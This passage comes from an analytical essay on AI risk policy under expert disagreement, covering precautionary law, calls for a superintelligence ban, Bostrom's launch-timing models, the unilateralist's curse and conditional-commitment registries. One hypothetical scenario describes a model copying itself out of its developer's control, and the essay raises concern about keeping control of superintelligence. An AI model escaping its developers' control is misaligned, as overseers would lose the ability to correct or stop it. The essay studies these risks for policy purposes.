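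The 75% figure is much higher than most experts' estimates. Gan repeats the calculations with 25%, 10% and 5% and finds the same productivity requirements, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If a regulator kept the ceiling fixed, the requirements would depend on which expert's estimate was used. If the pessimists in the running example are right and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 20%, the same arithmetic lowers the minimum productivity from 57% to about 31% of the assumed level, and Gan's plan works if productivity is at least about 43% of that level. If the optimists are right and the chance is 0.1%, the hazard never reaches the ceiling and the lab need not slow down. A fixed ceiling therefore restrains the lab only if the pessimists are right, but someone still has to assess the hazard each month, and the assessors may be as divided as the original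 panel.

The productivity of safety research may be easier to study than the chance of catastrophe, since researchers can at least check whether a method that works on one model still works on a stronger one. Evidence that ruled out anything below the assumed level would cut the customers' loss from 13% to 4.1% of five-year services, with the regulator still keeping both the ceiling and the deadline she promised. If the evidence showed instead that productivity could be below 57%, she would know before she started that she had to give up one of the two.

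## Does a safer-option default fit AI?

Under a safer-option default, governments would hold back advanced AI while credible experts disagreed about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Some lawyers think international law already supports this approach, and tens of thousands of people have signed a statement calling for such a rule. Critics reply that the experts' risk estimates are too poor to act on, or that holding back may not be the safer option.

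### A duty to act without consensus

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Scientists disagree about whether that threat exists, but the three lawyers think the precautionary principle covers such disputes. They treat it as a general principle that requires states to act, because it has spread from environmental law to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. They cite a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that states must take precautions when the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks."

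Human rights law, including the right to life, binds states and not companies, but it can oblige a state to protect people from what companies do. This matters for AI because private companies build most of the leading systems.

Both steps are open to dispute. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to bear the burden of proof, because developers know most about their own systems. Druzin and colleagues admit that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

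Even if the duty exists, it requires less than a safer-option default. States would have to assess the danger, take appropriate measures and cooperate. A government that required safety tests and shared the results could claim to comply while letting developers proceed. The test of "plausible indications" also depends little on how the experts divide, since one credible pessimist out of ten might satisfy it as well as five would.

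Druzin and colleagues come closest to justifying a ban when they argue that no scientific or military goal could be worth human extinction. That is true, but a government has to decide whether such a goal is worth a risk of extinction, which may be as small as the optimists' 0.1%.

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should postpone regulating AI until they know more, because its benefits are certain while experts don't agree that it threatens our existence. But a risk can be large on average even when experts disagree about it, like the 10.05% in the running example. His argument also depends on governments learning enough before the harm occurs. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in response to a similar argument about climate change.

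### Prohibition until the experts agree

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon as signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had 71,390 signatures by a later count, calls for the ban to last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

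This is a tie-breaking rule, although the signatories don't present it as one. The table assumes that "broad consensus" means nine experts out of ten, and compares their rule with the opposite rule, which allows the technology until nine out of ten call it dangerous.

| Experts who call it safe | Prohibit until there is consensus on safety | Allow until there is consensus on danger |
|---|---|---|
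| 9 of 10 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 7 of 10 | Wait | Proceed |
| 5 of 10 | Wait | Proceed |
| 3 of 10 | Wait | Proceed |
| 1 of 10 | Wait | Wait |

When experts are evenly split, the signatories' rule means waiting and the other rule means proceeding. The two rules also lead to different decisions when experts lean clearly to one side, so the default is a strong presumption that does far more than break exact ties.

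The rule depends on the experts' verdicts, which may not match the choice their probabilities support. With L at 3, proceeding has the higher expected value on both camps' figures. But experts who see a 20% chance of disaster would hardly say that developers will proceed safely, so the ban would stay. With L at 1,999, if all ten experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, they might well call the technology safe, and the ban would end even though holding back still had the higher expected value.

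The case for banning only superintelligence is stronger than the case for banning AI, because the narrower ban gives up less. Suppose L is 5 and people could get half of the benefit from ordinary AI tools. Superintelligence would then add only 0.5, while the loss from a disaster would be 5.5, because people would lose the tools' benefits too. The loss is now 11 times the gain, so the threshold falls from 16.7% to 8.3%. Someone who relied on the linear pool of 10.05% would proceed under the old threshold but hold back under the new one.

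The condition about public support concerns how much risk is acceptable, and experts have no special authority on that question. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, TheZvi reports the organisers' own polling, which found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The gap is wide, even allowing for some caution about campaigners' polls.

The harder problem is how the ban would end. If experts learn mainly from more advanced systems, the ban could keep them divided. Its end would also depend on whether the views of AI safety researchers, who are more worried, were given more weight than those of other experts.

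### Unreliable figures and missing triggers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to basing policy on the experts' probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that these forecasts rest on personal judgement, because there are no past AI-caused extinctions to count, as an insurer counts fires, and no theory that predicts what advanced AI will do, as physics predicts an asteroid's path. Success in forecasting elections or wars is little evidence of skill at predicting an event without precedent. They think governments need better grounds than this for costly restrictions that people can reasonably reject.

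Their objection is strong against a regulator who treats one pooled figure as accurate and compares it with a threshold. But it applies equally to the optimists' 0.1%. If the estimates are too unreliable to justify a ban, they are also too unreliable to show that a launch is acceptable, so the decision must rest on something else. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify doing so. This is reasonable when people risk their own lives, but harder to defend when a launch could kill people who never agreed to it.

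Critics also say that it is unclear what should trigger precautions against AI. Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent until someone has built it, so a ban on development needs an earlier trigger, such as the amount of computing power used or a capability test result. Bostrom (2026) doubts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that regulators could specify sensible safety criteria precisely enough.

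Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already written triggers of this kind. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how each company set capability levels at which it must strengthen its safeguards, and promised to withhold a system if the safeguards were missing. Such promises may be hard to keep. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards.

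### Which option is safer

In the running example, holding back is worth 0 whichever camp is right. But Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work drew much attention to the danger of extinction, now argues that holding back on superintelligence is itself dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

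His simplest model considers only people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have 40 more years on average. With it, they either all die at once or keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. In the terms used here, L is only 40/1,360, or 0.03, so both camps' figures favour launching. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would still be 33%.

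That model compares launching now with never launching. When people can also wait for safety research, the two camps disagree again. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% die each year. On that basis, experts who see a 20% risk should wait another year if research in that year would bring the risk below about 18%. If the risk fell by 30% a year, they would wait three years and launch at about 7%. The optimists would wait no more than about 15 days, even if research would remove the risk entirely, because after that ordinary deaths would outweigh the 0.1% chance of disaster.

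Bostrom's fuller models allow for discounting of the future, differences in quality of life, and safety tests. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most once they have the actual system. Long waits are best only if the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses neither too fast nor too slowly. He says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

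The biggest omission is people not yet born. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue at its present size, that superintelligence would not change the number of future people, and that a future year of life counts as much as a present one. The highest tolerable risk in the simplest model then falls from 97% to about 10% if humanity would last another 12,000 years, and to about 0.14% if it would last a million. Even that last figure is just above the optimists' estimate. The choice of whose lives to count therefore changes the answer far more than the experts' disagreement does.

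Bostrom is open about leaving future generations out. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk but put it off, and that he might never do it. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the omission reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also objects that most people want more than long and healthy lives for themselves, and that nobody has asked them. He thinks developers need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

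LessWrong commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar complaint about the surgery analogy, in which a planner decides for the patient. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the viewpoint as the whole truth, and that governments already do much more for living citizens than for distant generations. His description of governments is fair, but it does not address consent. A company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk without the agreement that a surgeon gets from a patient.

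Another commenter asked why the main analysis gave so little attention to other ways of extending life. Bostrom accepts that progress in medicine would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if ageing were about to slow by 90%, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

The general objection that precaution can itself lead to disaster also applies to AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) warns that a very cautious civilisation might block the technology that would have saved it from extinction, though he also sees danger in adopting risky technologies.

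Holding back might only let someone else take the lead. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less scrupulous developers, or to military projects if the pause exempts national security. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. Druzin and colleagues describe the same race but see it as the reason for international law, because no company or country can safely stop alone.

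Whether a country should join a race depends partly on whether joining would add to the danger. Suppose L is 19, a rival will launch regardless, and a country that stays out gets half the benefit if there is no disaster. If both launches would succeed or fail together, joining is better at any probability of disaster. If each launch has a separate chance of causing a disaster, the pessimists think joining raises the total chance from 20% to 36%. They value joining at −6.2 and staying out at −3.4, while the optimists value joining at 0.96 and staying out at 0.48. A rival's launch is therefore a good reason to join only for someone who thinks the launches share the same risk or who already sides with the optimists.

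### When the most optimistic developer decides

If several developers can each launch a technology without the others' agreement, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, even when experts are evenly split on the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

Suppose five developers each consult one expert, who is equally likely to come from either camp. With L at 5 or 19, a developer who hears "0.1%" launches and one who hears "20%" holds back. If their advice is independent, the chance that all five hold back is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. At least one developer launches in the other 97% of cases, even though the experts are evenly divided.

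The next table shows how well different arrangements avoid mistakes. Here a dangerous technology always causes a disaster, a safe one never does, and each of the five developers independently judges correctly 80% of the time.

| Who decides | Chance of launching a dangerous technology | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 20% | 20% |
| Any of the five can launch | 67% | 0.03% |
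| A majority of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic developer then decides for everyone. The best rule depends on L. If the technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous and L is 19, the expected loss from mistakes is 6.4 when anyone can launch, 0.58 under majority rule and 0.34 under unanimity. If L is 5, majority rule does better, with an expected loss of 0.17 compared with 0.34 under unanimity. Requiring broad consensus is therefore easiest to defend when the possible disaster is very large compared with the benefit.

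A developer can also correct for the curse without any agreement. Its decision to launch makes a difference only if the other four hold back. In that case, four developers have judged the launch dangerous and one has judged it safe, and together these judgements favour danger by 64 to 1. A developer that is alone in wanting to launch should therefore usually conclude that it has made a mistake.

Real AI companies are less independent than this. They hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same studies, so five of them may make the same error. If their judgements always agreed, the curse would disappear, but a vote among them would be no better than a single opinion. They also compete, and a company that expects a rival to launch has a reason to launch first, whatever it believes about the danger. Private caution cannot remove that reason, but a binding rule could.

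### Measures that both camps could accept

Some precautions are worth taking on either camp's figures. Suppose L is 19 and a safeguard would cut the chance of disaster by 80% but use up 1% of the technology's benefit (0.01). On the optimists' figure, the safeguard raises the value of proceeding from 0.98 to 0.986. On the pessimists' figure, it raises the value from −3 to 0.19, so they would now agree with the optimists that proceeding with the safeguard is better than holding back.

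Such agreement depends on the safeguard involving little loss, because the optimists would reject it if the loss exceeded 0.016. The safeguard also has to be effective, because the pessimists would still want to hold back if it only halved the risk. Governments can look for safeguards that the optimists want for other reasons, such as better defences against hackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Rather than restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, they would build resilience by preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Governments could protect whistleblowers, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and require companies to report incidents. These measures help even if nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe. But society can't recover from extinction, so the pessimists will accept resilience alongside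 prevention but not as a replacement for it.

Mengesha draws on robust decision making, a method in which analysts test policies against hundreds of possible futures and look for one that performs tolerably in most of them. He observes that people who can't agree on the probabilities may still be able to say what they would do if a particular warning appeared. He proposes a public registry of such plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

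Conditional promises suit an even split because an optimist who thinks the warning will never come expects to give up little by making one, while a pessimist gets a commitment she expects to need. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

The registry would do little about a disaster that came without warning. Druzin and colleagues fear such a disaster because people might have only one chance to keep control of a superintelligent system. A company could also choose a trigger so extreme that it would never have to act. Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the better investment against existential risk, and offers the registry for cases where prevention fails.

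### Positions in autumn 2026

Early in 2026, Haggstrom criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for insisting that developers must push ahead with more capable AI. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

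A company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it cannot coordinate the industry's pace alone. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Voluntary delays like this can prevent some accidents, but the most optimistic company is still free to continue.

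The US government also refused to slow AI down. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it. On the same day, he and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can all support audits. But the accord has no legal force, so a company whose auditors found a serious danger could decide for itself whether to proceed.
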